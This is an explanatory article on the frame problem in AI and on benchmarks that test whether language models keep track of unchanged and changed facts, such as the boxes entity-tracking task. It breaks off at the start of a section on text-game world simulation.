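# How well language models track what stays the same after actions and edits

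## What does it mean to infer that something has not changed?

Reasoning about action and change is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out what is true after something happens. Suppose a program knows some facts about a room, someone moves a cup from the table to the shelf, and the program has to describe the room as it is now. The cup is on the shelf, but most of the other facts have not changed. The program has to infer that the cup is still white and the door is still shut, because it was told only that the cup moved. People make such inferences without noticing, but researchers in the 1960s found it surprisingly hard to get machines to make them, and they named this difficulty the frame problem.

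Language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now face the same task. A model that follows a story, checks a plan or changes one clause of a contract has to keep the rest as it was. The older work is still the best place to start because it made explicit what the conclusion "this has not changed" depends on.

### The cost of saying what stays the same

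A state is the full set of facts that hold in a described world at one moment. A fluent is a fact whose truth or value can change over time, such as where the cup is. An action is something an agent does that takes the world from one state to the next.

With very few fluents, one could list which state each action leads to from every state, but this soon becomes impractical as fluents are added. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten light bulbs, each on or off. They have 1,024 possible states, and a state-by-state description of flipping one switch would have to cover all of them, although the flip affects only one bulb. It is simpler to write that the flip changes this bulb and let the reader infer that the other nine stay the same.

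A formal proof cannot rely on common sense to fill in what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this in 1969 while using the situation calculus, a logical language for saying which fluents hold in a situation and which hold in the situation that results from an action. They wanted to prove that a person who looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because their premises did not guarantee that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other party was still at home. They patched the premises, admitted that the patch was ad hoc, and named the general difficulty the frame problem, which is the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

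*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules: after someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it has the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that the object is in the garden. They do not imply that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

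The obvious fix is to add the missing statements. A frame axiom states that a given action does not affect a given fluent. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Each axiom is trivial, but there are many of them. With n actions and m fluents there are n × m pairs, and nearly every pair needs a frame axiom because most actions leave most fluents unchanged. If there are ten actions and 50 fluents, and each action changes two fluents, then 20 of the 500 pairs describe changes and the other 480 need frame axioms. Each additional fluent requires up to ten more.

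Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, point out that someone has to think of all the axioms stating what actions leave unchanged, and that a program then has to reason efficiently despite having to handle them all. Their examples of actions that do not change an object's colour include opening a door and electing a new prime minister of Canada.

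### STRIPS: edit the state and keep the rest

McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched a way out, which was to describe an action by the fluents it changes and to presume all the others unchanged. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, made a problem-solving program that works this way. Its state is a set of facts. Each action has a precondition (what must hold before anyone can perform it), a delete list (the facts it ends) and an add list (the facts it brings about). The rule for computing the next state is one line:

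new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

For the cup, suppose the old state holds two facts.

```
old state:     at(cup, table), colour(cup, white)

action:        move the cup from the table to the shelf
precondition:  at(cup, table)
delete list:   at(cup, table)
add list:      at(cup, shelf)

new state:     at(cup, shelf), colour(cup, white)
```

The program checks that the cup is on the table, deletes that fact and adds the new location. The cup's colour carries over to the new state because the program removes only the facts on the action's delete list. No rule has to state that moving a cup leaves its colour unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew McDermott called this family of methods the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program modifies only the parts of the data that represent something that changed. Ten actions now need ten descriptions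 and none of the 480 frame axioms.

The procedure works only if its lists are correct. If the author forgets to put at(cup, table) on the delete list, the program records the cup in two places at once and cannot detect the error.

### Successor state axioms: ask what could have changed it

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, achieved a similar economy without leaving logic. STRIPS goes through the actions and records what each one changes. Reiter went through the fluents and recorded which actions can change each one. Every fluent gets a single successor state axiom: the fluent holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false. In symbols, for any action a that is possible in situation s,

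F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here, do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing a in s, γ⁺ gives the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ gives the conditions under which a makes F false.

Bacchus and colleagues show how to derive such an axiom for the fluent "broken". They begin with ordinary statements of effects: dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb exploding next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. The ways of becoming broken go into γ⁺, and the way of becoming unbroken goes into γ⁻. The key step is to assume that these are *all* the ways the fluent can change. An object that was whole and is now broken must therefore have been dropped or been next to a bomb when it exploded. If neither happened, it is still whole. The frame axioms now follow from the statements of effects, so they don't have to be written separately.

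The cup needs one axiom for its colour and one for each place where it might be. In words:

- The cup is white after an action if and only if the action paints it white, or it was white before and the action does not paint it some other colour.
- The cup is on the shelf after an action if and only if the action moves it to the shelf, or it was on the shelf before and the action does not move it elsewhere.

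Let the action be "move the cup to the shelf". The cup is then on the shelf, because the action puts it there. The axiom for the table has the same form as the one for the shelf, and it makes "the cup is on the table" false, since the action takes the cup somewhere else. As for the colour, moving is not painting, so the action does not make the cup white. But the cup was white, and the action does not paint it another colour, so it is white still. (The theory has to include the premise that moving and painting are different actions. Logic does not supply even that.)

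Fifty fluents need 50 axioms, but how much this shortens the description depends on the domain. Plaisted (2020), in *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting*, observes that an axiom becomes very long if thousands of actions affect its fluent, and that when an action's outcome is uncertain, it may be hard to say under what conditions the action changes anything.

STRIPS and Reiter's axioms are written quite differently, but in both, it follows that a moved cup is still white for the same reason. Someone has described what moving does, the description doesn't mention colour, and the method treats the description as complete. Inferring that something has not changed therefore means assuming that the action has no effects beyond those described, and the inference is only as reliable as that assumption.

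### A default that has to give way

The general form of that assumption is the inertia default, the rule that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states the rule as "Generally, things remain as they were". The word "generally" is important because the rule has to be defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn conclusions drawn from it.

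Suppose a theory includes the rule that moving an object never changes its colour, and someone moves a white cup into a pot of blue paint. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding sentences to a theory never removes a conclusion. The rule still implies that the cup is white, the new information implies that it is blue, and the theory contradicts itself. Writing the exceptions into the rule beforehand doesn't help much, because the list of exceptions is open-ended. We want to be able to conclude that the cup is white without having thought about paint pots, and to withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the cup went into one.

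In *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance*, Buccafurri, Faber and Leone model inertia by ranking rules by specificity. General rules keep each fluent true or false from one time step to the next. More specific rules describe the effects of actions and override the general rules when they conflict, so a fluent keeps its value unless an action's effect contradicts it.

Treating the default as a rule to believe the history with the least change can fail to give the right answer, as Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in the 1980s with the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a living person. The person should die, but in a rival history the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person survives. The intended history has one exception to inertia (the person stops being alive), and the rival has a different one (the gun stops being loaded). Neither set of exceptions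 includes the other, so, as Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain, a method that minimises exceptions accepts both histories. In the version that Buccafurri and colleagues use, the shot also empties the gun, so counting changes favours the history in which the person survives, with one change after loading against two. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which changes come as late as possible, which gives the right answer here but wrong ones elsewhere. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues conclude that one should reject histories with changes that no action caused, rather than minimise change. Reiter's axioms do this, since they do not include waiting among the actions that unload a gun.

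An action can also have indirect effects, or ramifications, which follow from it through some further rule. If a spoon is resting in the cup, moving the cup moves the spoon. The ramification problem is how to derive such effects without writing all of them into the description of every action. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. In *On Action Theory Change*, Varzinczak (2010) imagines an agent that has a valid token for the coffee machine but cannot buy a coffee because its arm is rusty and stuck.

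Indirect effects complicate everything above. If the state also records that the spoon is on the table, the STRIPS description of moving the cup will leave it there, a mistake produced by the inertia default itself. Bacchus and colleagues warn that their derivation assumes a world without rules that tie fluents together. Such rules can carry hidden effects, which make the list of ways a fluent can change incomplete.

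Whether most things stay the same after an action also depends on the choice of fluents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the term "fridgeon", which applies to every particle while his fridge is running and to none while it is off. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Nobody would describe a kitchen in terms of fridgeons, but the example shows that "most things stay as they were" is true relative to a sensible vocabulary, which a person has to choose in a formal system.

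Fikes and Nilsson chose the subtraction rule, and whoever writes a successor state axiom vouches for its completeness, so in both cases a person also supplied the persistence. Nobody does either for a language model. Training rewards the model for predicting text, and its developers need not supply a delete list, a catalogue of fluents or any statement that things generally stay as they were. Philosophers dispute whether the frame problem even arises for networks of this general kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Still, a model may well answer that the cup is white after the move. It may have learned an implicit frame assumption, an inertia default that nobody gave it as a rule, or it may have repeated "white" because that was the colour word in the story. We can find out which only by testing, since the absence of a written rule is consistent with both.

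## How can a test distinguish inference from copying?

A correct answer about an unchanged fact is weak evidence of inference. A program that finds the last colour word attached to "cup" would correctly label a white cup as white after it is moved, while ignoring the move. Such a program can score well on a test that mixes changed and unchanged facts if most of the facts are unchanged.

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a test that exposes the problem. A text lists the contents of several boxes, then describes operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to state what the boxes contain at the end. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that on a seven-box version, Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, was right about 97.93% of the boxes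 that no operation had touched and 4.34% of the others. The second figure is no better than guessing among the objects that the text mentions together with the box.

The model's overall score of 28.67% reflects nearly perfect copying and almost no updating, rather than a modest ability to do the task. The three figures imply that about 26% of the questions were about untouched boxes. If 75% had been, the same model would have scored about 75% overall without being any better at following what happens to a box.

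### Four explanations of a correct answer

The simplest explanation is that the model copies the last mention of a fact. This works better than repeating the initial state, because texts often state new values. "Someone moves the cup to the shelf" mentions the cup with its new location, so a model that copies the last mention gets that location right, as well as the cup's old colour. Copying fails when a fact changes and the text doesn't state the new value. After "Remove the car from Box 0", the car's last mention is still next to Box 0, which no longer contains it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that a model that copies every object mentioned with a box cannot succeed once operations change the box's contents.

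A model that copies should therefore make update errors in which old values survive. *What's the Plan?* (2024) examined 30 mistakes that models made when predicting the results of actions and found errors of this kind, such as describing a door as still locked after someone had unlocked it. Copying would not cause a model to alter facts unrelated to the action, but *ProRAC* (2025) reports that models sometimes do this too, so copying can't fully explain how they answer.

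A correct answer can also come from the answer format. In state-difference prediction, the model writes only what changed, and whatever it omits counts as unchanged. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, used this format for text games alongside full-state prediction, in which the model writes the whole new state. For state-difference prediction, they prompted the model to leave the list of modified objects empty if no object was added or modified. An empty list is therefore a correct prediction for every unchanged fact. The scoring procedure carries those facts forward, as the STRIPS program did when it kept everything not on a delete list.

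If the model answers correctly because of the format, it should do so less often when it has to write out the full state. But a drop in correct answers would not prove that the format was responsible, because a longer answer also gives the model more chances to make transcription errors.

In *Grid-Bench* (2026), by Xu, Song and colleagues, a model reads a grid of numbers, a set of rules and a series of events, then lists every nonzero cell of the final grid. Any cell it leaves out counts as zero, whereas some other formats treat omissions as unchanged. The model therefore has to write a 3 again to preserve it, but it can leave out a cell that stays empty and still be correct. For this reason, Xu and colleagues also score an answer in which every cell is zero, which matches about half of the cells.

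The model may instead have learned what particular actions affect, for example that painting changes colour and that moving changes location but not colour. This is like having a separate frame axiom for each pair of action and property. Such a model does infer its answers, and it should be right about changed and unchanged facts alike. But its knowledge doesn't cover actions that were absent from its training, and that knowledge can lead to wrong answers when a story has unusual rules.

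*Code over Words* (2026) studied the second situation by giving models rules that conflict with what they learned in training. The models fell back on their learned associations even after explicitly acknowledging the contrary rules, and larger models did worse than smaller ones when the conflict was strong. The paper calls this "semantic inertia", meaning that a meaning learned in training persists despite evidence in the text. The term is unrelated to the inertia default.

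The remaining explanation is a general inertia default. A model with this default will keep a fact's value even when the action or property is new to it, and will give up the old value when there is evidence of change. Both behaviors are necessary. In its version of the Yale shooting problem, *A Temporal Description Logic for Reasoning about Actions and Plans* (2011) concludes that the gun is still loaded because there is "no evidence to the contrary". If someone had unloaded the gun, a system that still called it loaded would only be copying the earlier value.

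Repeating an old value can be correct. A STRIPS program also copies facts forward, but only after checking that the action doesn't delete them. If a model repeats old values except where something in the text changes them, its behaviour fits the inertia default, whatever happens inside it. A test therefore has to check whether the model stops repeating a value once the text changes it.

Once a model has to write out the full state, the format no longer explains its correct answers. The other three explanations can still be separated with a story about a white cup and a blue door and an invented verb, "to glorp":

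| What happens to the white cup | Copying the last mention | Knowledge of particular actions | General inertia default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves it | white | white | white |
| Someone paints it the same colour as the door | white | blue | blue |
| Someone glorps it, and the text says nothing about glorping | white | no prediction | white |
| Someone glorps it, and an opening rule says that glorping gives an object the door's colour | white | no prediction | blue |

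The test needs both glorping cases, because a copier passes the one without a rule and a model could pass the one with a rule just by following instructions. A model with the inertia default should pass both. The rule should come before the story and should not contain the word "blue", or a copier might pick up the right colour by luck. The tester should also ask the model separately what glorping does, since a model that can't apply the rule will fail for a reason unrelated to persistence. Some models may reply that nobody can tell what colour a glorped cup is. That answer is defensible for an unknown verb, but it is evidence against a default that extends to unfamiliar actions.

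Kim and Schuster trained T5, a smaller language model, on examples of the boxes task and found that it could track objects that were not in those examples. This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised facts about particular objects. But new objects are an easier test than new actions, because a model that has learned what "put" and "remove" do can apply that knowledge to any object.

### Scoring changed and unchanged facts separately

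The plainest score is per-value accuracy, the share of all facts in the predicted state that are correct. Exact match is stricter and counts an answer as correct only if every value is correct. Neither shows whether a model failed to preserve something or failed to update it. For this, one can divide the facts into those whose final value differs from the initial one and those whose final value is the same, and compute accuracy on each group. Xu and colleagues do this for the cells of their grids. If a state has N facts, of which C changed and U did not, then for a single answer

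overall accuracy = (C/N) × accuracy on changed facts + (U/N) × accuracy on unchanged facts

The copy baseline repeats the initial state and ignores every action. It gets all the unchanged facts right and all the changed ones wrong, so its overall accuracy is U/N, the fraction of facts that are unchanged. Its exact match is zero whenever at least one fact has changed.

Suppose ten facts describe a kitchen. Someone moves the cup to the shelf and switches on the lamp, which changes two facts and leaves eight unchanged. One answer copies the initial state. A second answer correctly lists the cup as on the shelf and the lamp as on, but it also lists the window as shut, although it was open and nobody touched it.

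| Answer | Overall | Unchanged facts | Changed facts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the initial state | 80% | 100% | 0% | fails |
| Both changes right, window wrong | 90% | 87.5% | 100% | fails |

Both answers fail exact match, and their overall accuracy differs by only ten points. The separate scores show that the copy has two update errors and no persistence errors, while the other answer has one persistence error and no update errors. If the other answer had also got the door wrong, its overall accuracy would have been 80%, the same as the copy's. Accuracy on unchanged facts alone would be an even worse guide, because it ranks the copy first.

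An overall score can rank two models in the opposite order from their scores on the boxes that operations touched. Kim and colleagues compared Llama 7B with a version trained further on arithmetic. The arithmetic version scored lower overall (27.55% against 28.67%) but slightly higher on the touched boxes (5.85% against 4.34%). Neither model beat the guessing baseline on those boxes, so the difference matters little in practice, but it shows that a loss on untouched boxes can hide a gain on the rest.

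It also helps to divide update errors, as Wang and colleagues do, into values that the model failed to change and values that it changed incorrectly. Copying would produce the first kind of error. If a model changes the temperature of a pot of water but gets the number wrong, its answer still reflects that the temperature changes.

The copy baseline has to be computed on the same examples as the model's score, because it depends on the number of events. On the grids for which GPT-5.6 Sol returned a valid answer, copying the initial grid gets 63.0% of the cells right after 16 events and 51.0% after 64. A model that scored 65% in both cases would beat copying by 2 percentage points after 16 events and by 14 after 64. Test designers can also make copying less accurate. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, the operations leave some boxes unchanged. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient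 Entity Tracking* (2024) includes a harder variant that puts objects in only half of the boxes, so that each object goes through more operations.

Exact match has a different weakness. If a model gets each fact right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all N facts right with probability p^N, which falls as the state gets larger. At 99% accuracy per fact, this is about 90% for ten facts, 37% for 100 facts and 8% for the 256 cells of the larger grids in Grid-Bench. A model can therefore score low on exact match for a large state while making very few errors.

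Errors are rarely independent, because a model that misses one event may get everything that depends on it wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers of 100 facts each and gets 99% of the facts right. Exact match is 0% if every answer contains one error, but 99% if all the errors fall in one answer. Both per-fact accuracy and exact match are needed to tell these cases apart.

Per-value accuracy also depends on which answers can be read and scored. Xu and colleagues count an unreadable grid as an exact-match failure but exclude it from cell accuracy. At the longest history length, Claude 5 Sonnet returned a valid grid in only 58 of 192 cases, so its cell accuracy there covers less than a third of the tasks.

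### What can distort the comparison

Classifying facts by whether their initial and final values match misclassifies a fact that changes and then changes back. If someone takes the cup to the shelf and later returns it to the table, its location counts as unchanged, and copying the initial state gives the right answer. A model that follows the first move but misses the second will answer "shelf". The test counts this as a persistence error, although the model missed an update. This can also happen in Grid-Bench, where reflecting the same region twice restores it.

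One remedy is to group questions by how many operations affected the box in question, as Kim and colleagues do when they report results. A box with no operations really has been left alone, but a box with one or more may still hold objects that nobody moved. In one of their examples, someone moves a map into a box that already contains a bag and a machine. The model must add the map and keep the other two objects, so a wrong answer about the whole box could mean that it failed to do either. Scoring each object separately would distinguish these errors. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of reversals by giving the model the true previous state each time and asking for a single step.

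A fact's position in the text also matters. A changed fact usually comes up again when the change happens, while an unchanged one may appear only in the opening description. If a model does worse on the unchanged fact, this may be because it retrieves recent statements more easily. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a bias of this kind. GPT-4o had to answer up to 250 queries without contradicting itself and did so in 27 of 200 trials. The paper attributes the failures partly to later queries overriding earlier constraints. But appearing early can also make a fact easier to retrieve. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that the positional links models use to connect an object with its box are strongest at the beginning and end of the text.

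A tester can control for position by shuffling the order of the opening facts and by comparing changed and unchanged facts at the same distance from their last mention. In the boxes test, a tester can also look only at boxes that no operation touched and vary the number of operations on the other boxes, so that the correct answer stays the same while the intervening text grows. Grid-Bench includes a condition with no events, in which the model just has to reproduce the initial grid. The six models do this almost perfectly, so an inability to write out a grid can't by itself explain their failures when there are events. But this condition also removes the text of the events, so it can't separate the effect of the changes from the effect of a longer prompt.

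Many tests include a statement to the model that everything else stays the same. Five of the eight rule descriptions in Grid-Bench have one. The rule for painting, for example, ends with "All other cells remain unchanged." A model that preserves those cells may be following an instruction, so its success is weak evidence that it would assume they stay the same without being told. The rules for recolouring a connected region, moving objects and compressing rows contain no such general statement. Comparing these three with the other five would not isolate the effect of the statement, because the operations also differ in difficulty. A clean test would use the same operation with and without the statement.

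Worked examples can convey the same information less directly. The recolouring prompt shows a row of cells before and after an event, and the cells outside the region keep their values. Kim and colleagues' prompt for the boxes test includes a solved case in which two boxes still have their original contents after six operations on the others. Wang and colleagues have a condition without game rules, but the prompt still includes example transitions. Tang and colleagues give their models no solved examples, only the opening description, the operations and the start of a sentence about one box. This comes closer to showing a model's default assumptions, although the model may have learned what putting, removing and moving normally do.

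## Do models keep track of objects that a story leaves alone?

Researchers were testing whether programs can follow a changing situation well before Kim and Schuster put objects in boxes. In 2015, Jason Weston and colleagues published bAbI, a set of toy question-answering tasks, some of which tell short stories about people carrying things from room to room and then ask where a person or thing is now. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, used chess. A language model trained on written records of games reads the moves so far and must predict a legal next move. To do this reliably, it needs to track where all the pieces are, including those that haven't moved since the start. Some of the illegal moves it predicted passed through another piece.

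In the Alchemy part of SCONE, a 2016 dataset written in ordinary English, a text lists the coloured liquids in seven beakers and then gives instructions, such as pouring one beaker into another. In 2021, Li and colleagues used Alchemy to study two language models, T5 and BART. They trained a small classifier to predict each beaker's contents from a model's internal activity, and it was correct about 75% of the time.

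Kim and Schuster reanalysed this result and found that copying could explain most of it. After each instruction the classifier had to report on all seven beakers, but an instruction affects at most two. As a result, copying the initial contents would give the right answer for 62.7% of the beakers (the copy baseline). Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and ended up empty, which a reader can infer from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what was in the beaker. The classifier scored 86.8% on these two groups together and 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of beakers.

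### The boxes task, worked by hand

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task to rule out these shortcuts. For each scenario, a program fills seven boxes with about two objects each (never more than three), drawn from 100 nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". It then picks 12 put, remove and move operations at random, choosing only from those possible at each step, so nobody removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it.

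The model reads the opening description and between 0 and 12 operations, then completes a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". The answer is correct if it names everything in the box and nothing else, in any order. Asking about all 7 boxes at all 13 stages gives 91 questions for each of the 2,200 scenarios.

In one of Kim and Schuster's examples, someone moves the glass from Box 6 to Box 4, puts a gift into Box 5 and moves the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. Then they put milk into Box 4 and remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3. The question is about Box 6.

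| Box | At the start | What happens to it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | nothing | painting |
| 1 | bell | nothing | bell |
| 2 | guitar | guitar out | empty |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | mirror and sheet out | egg |
| 4 | chemical | glass in, milk in | chemical, glass, milk |
| 5 | disk, wire | gift in | disk, wire, gift |
| 6 | glass, knife | glass out, guitar in | knife, guitar |

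For Box 6, the reader starts with the glass and the knife, removes the glass, adds the guitar and ignores the other three operations. Repeating the opening description would get only two of the seven boxes right. But seven of the original 11 objects stayed where they were, five of them in boxes that the operations affected, so the task involves more persistence than the number of unaffected boxes suggests.

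Kim and Schuster took several precautions against copying. They left out any operation that simply empties a box, because it would make the earlier text irrelevant. They grouped the results by number of operations and by whether a box's final contents differed from its initial contents. They also set a demanding guessing baseline, which picks up to three objects at random from those the text mentions in the same clause as the box.

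A model could also succeed by imitating the two solved examples in the prompt. One version of the test checks for this by using different nouns and phrasing in the solved examples than in the question. The examples involve picking up a furby and placing it into Container C, while the question still involves moving cars from Box 1 to Box 3.

### Copying in GPT-3, tracking in GPT-3.5

The original experiments tested two sizes of Flan-T5, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), GPT-3 with 175 billion, and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Flan-T5 seemed to ignore the operations, as it was nearly always right when a box ended up as it had started and almost never right when it didn't.

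GPT-3 also mostly repeated the opening description, but it became less accurate as more operations affected a box, even when the box ended up with its initial contents. The contents of these boxes had changed and then changed back, so the mistakes may come from missing an update rather than from losing track of something that stayed the same.

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the four models that consistently beat the guessing baseline on changed boxes. Its accuracy fell as operations accumulated, but after seven operations on the same box it still got the full contents right more than 25% of the time. A constant error rate could produce a figure like that, since a model that handled each operation correctly with probability 0.82, independently of the others, would get all seven right about 25% of the time.

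Changing the nouns and phrasing lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy only slightly, and only when more than two operations affected the box. It also did only slightly worse without solved examples, so it evidently didn't need to be shown that untouched boxes keep their contents. GPT-4, which Kim and Schuster added later, did considerably better than GPT-3.5, though its accuracy also declined with each further operation.

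Smaller models can learn the task. After training on it, T5 was nearly perfect on new scenarios of the same kind. A copy of T5 that had not first been pretrained on ordinary text almost always answered that the box was empty, so pretraining evidently mattered. When the training examples had at most two operations, T5 was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences. Its accuracy fell much further when the phrasing changed, and it did no better than guessing when the sequences were longer and the phrasing was also different.

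The published curves combine results for all untouched boxes, whether two or 12 operations have happened elsewhere, so they can't show whether a model gradually loses track of an untouched box as those operations accumulate.

### Does training on code help?

GPT-3.5's training data included a lot of program code, while GPT-3's was mainly prose. Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the difference, since writing correct code requires keeping track of each variable's current value. GPT-3.5 was also trained on human feedback, but code-davinci-002, an earlier version without that training, still beat the GPT-3 models. OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so the comparison was only suggestive.

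Kim and colleagues therefore compared pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained further on code. The pairs were Llama 2 and Code Llama at three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma and CodeGemma. In the DeepSeek pair and the two larger Llama pairs, the code model was consistently better on boxes that operations had touched. The 13-billion-parameter Code Llama was also better on untouched boxes. At 70 billion, the base model already got almost all of the untouched boxes right, which left little room to improve.

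Model size and the amount of code in the training data both seem to matter. The smallest Code Llama gained little and did no better than guessing on touched boxes. DeepSeek-Coder is about as small but improved clearly. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens of code (a token is a word or piece of a word), compared with 500 billion for Code Llama. The best model in the study, the largest Code Llama with additional training to follow instructions, reached 64.9% accuracy on touched boxes.

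Extra training on mathematics helped much less. At 34 billion parameters, Llemma, a mathematical version of Code Llama, scored 47.86% on touched boxes, compared with 45.46% for Code Llama. Extra training on arithmetic lowered Llama 7B's accuracy on untouched boxes by 8.6 points, to 89.33%.

The results show that a lot of further training on code helps models track objects, but not how much of the benefit is specific to code. Each code model had more training in total than its partner, and no pair includes a model that received the same amount of extra prose. Kim and colleagues also warn against concluding that training on mathematics doesn't help, because one of their mathematical datasets was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data.

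### Stories, written steps and reasoning models

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) object that the boxes task is closer to executing a program than to reading. They wrote short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places, and asked language models where one object ended up. They also gave the stories to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer.

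When the human participants had to produce the location themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest ones they saw. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% throughout. Even Pythia 410M, a tiny model, matched the participants when it only had to give the right location a higher probability than a wrong one. The models also handled invented nouns, so they were not relying only on where such objects usually go.

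This makes it less likely that a model needs billions of parameters and specialised code training to follow a story at all. The result is consistent with the poor scores on the box task, because the story question is easier. If a story names the place where someone puts an object down, the last mention of the object contains the answer. To list everything in a box, a model has to combine several sentences and leave out objects that have been removed. The comparison with humans also depends on the time limits. Kim and Schuster did not formally test people on their task, but had no trouble doing it themselves when they could reread the text.

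Most of these experiments required an immediate answer. If a model writes out intermediate steps first (chain of thought), it can record the state after each event and refer back to it. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on a simple problem. Three people stand in a line, pairs of them swap places up to ten times, and the model says whether one person is now to the left or right of another. A control that answers from the initial order and ignores the swaps serves as a copy baseline.

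| Share correct after | 0 swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, immediate answer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B, written steps | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, written steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Initial order, ignoring the swaps | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

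Llama 3 70B was roughly at chance after two swaps when it didn't write out its steps, but was still right 84% of the time after ten swaps when it did. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes with or without written steps. Each figure comes from only 50 sequences, so differences of a few points mean little. The test also barely measures persistence, because each swap leaves only one of the three people in place.

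Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, do even better on at least one other tracking test. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how much a model can track and, separately, how far it can count. Thirteen of the models could run with reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised the tracking measure in 12 of them, by a median factor of 4.6, but hardly changed the counting measure (a factor of 1.07). The size of the tracking gain is very uncertain, with an interval from 2.5 to 59, but its direction matches what Rezaee and colleagues found for Llama.

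There appear to be no published scores on the boxes task for the frontier reasoning models of late 2026. Tang and colleagues, who predicted new failure cases from an analysis of model internals, used the task this year, but they tested models from 2024 or earlier that answered immediately. Since GPT-4o was nearly perfect on the swaps, a current reasoning model would probably do very well on 12 operations and seven boxes, though this is a guess and would not extend to long texts. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B followed a chain of six variable updates in all 30 trials when the text was about 2,000 tokens long, but in only 10 of 30 at 28,000 tokens.

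### What the boxes can show about persistence

A model can get an untouched box right by copying its description, so the knife in Box 6 is a better test. To get that box right, the model has to keep the knife in its answer but leave out the glass, even though the opening sentence mentions them together.

Even so, a model can easily get the knife right by leaving every object where it is unless a later sentence names it. This always works in the standard version of the task, because the text names each object whenever it moves, and each object is in only one box, so "the glass" can only mean one glass. A model that followed this rule would have a kind of inertia default, but it would equate not being mentioned again with not changing.

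Kim and Schuster made two harder versions of the task, in which a model can't always tell whether an object has moved by checking whether its name appears again. The first adds an operation that moves the contents of a box without listing them. For example, Box 2 contains the tea, and someone moves the contents of Box 2 to Box 6. The tea has moved, although the word "tea" never appears again. The second version has objects that share a noun. A red guitar is in Box 0 and a blue one in Box 2, and someone moves "the guitar" from Box 2. The red guitar stays in Box 0, although the word "guitar" appears in the description of the move.

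GPT-3.5 beat the guessing baseline on both versions when there were few operations, but its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number grew. GPT-4 did considerably better. T5, after training on these versions, made almost all its mistakes on questions where it had to work out from context which objects an operation referred to. So the easy rule may well account for part of the success on the standard task. We can't tell how large a part, because the scores are for whole boxes rather than single objects.

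The harder versions still involve only one kind of fluent, location, and a few familiar actions, so a model could get a perfect score just by knowing how those actions work. The boxes also have no further rules that produce indirect effects, so a model never has to infer that an object has changed when no operation acted on it.

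## Can models predict the next state of a world described in text?

Text games describe richer worlds than the boxes task. The player types a command such as "turn on sink", and a program works out what happens and describes the result. The program keeps a full record of the state, which may include the temperature of a pot, the stage of a washing machine's cycle or how hungry a young bird is. Some of these change even if the player does nothing. Researchers can check a language model's prediction of the new state against the program's record.

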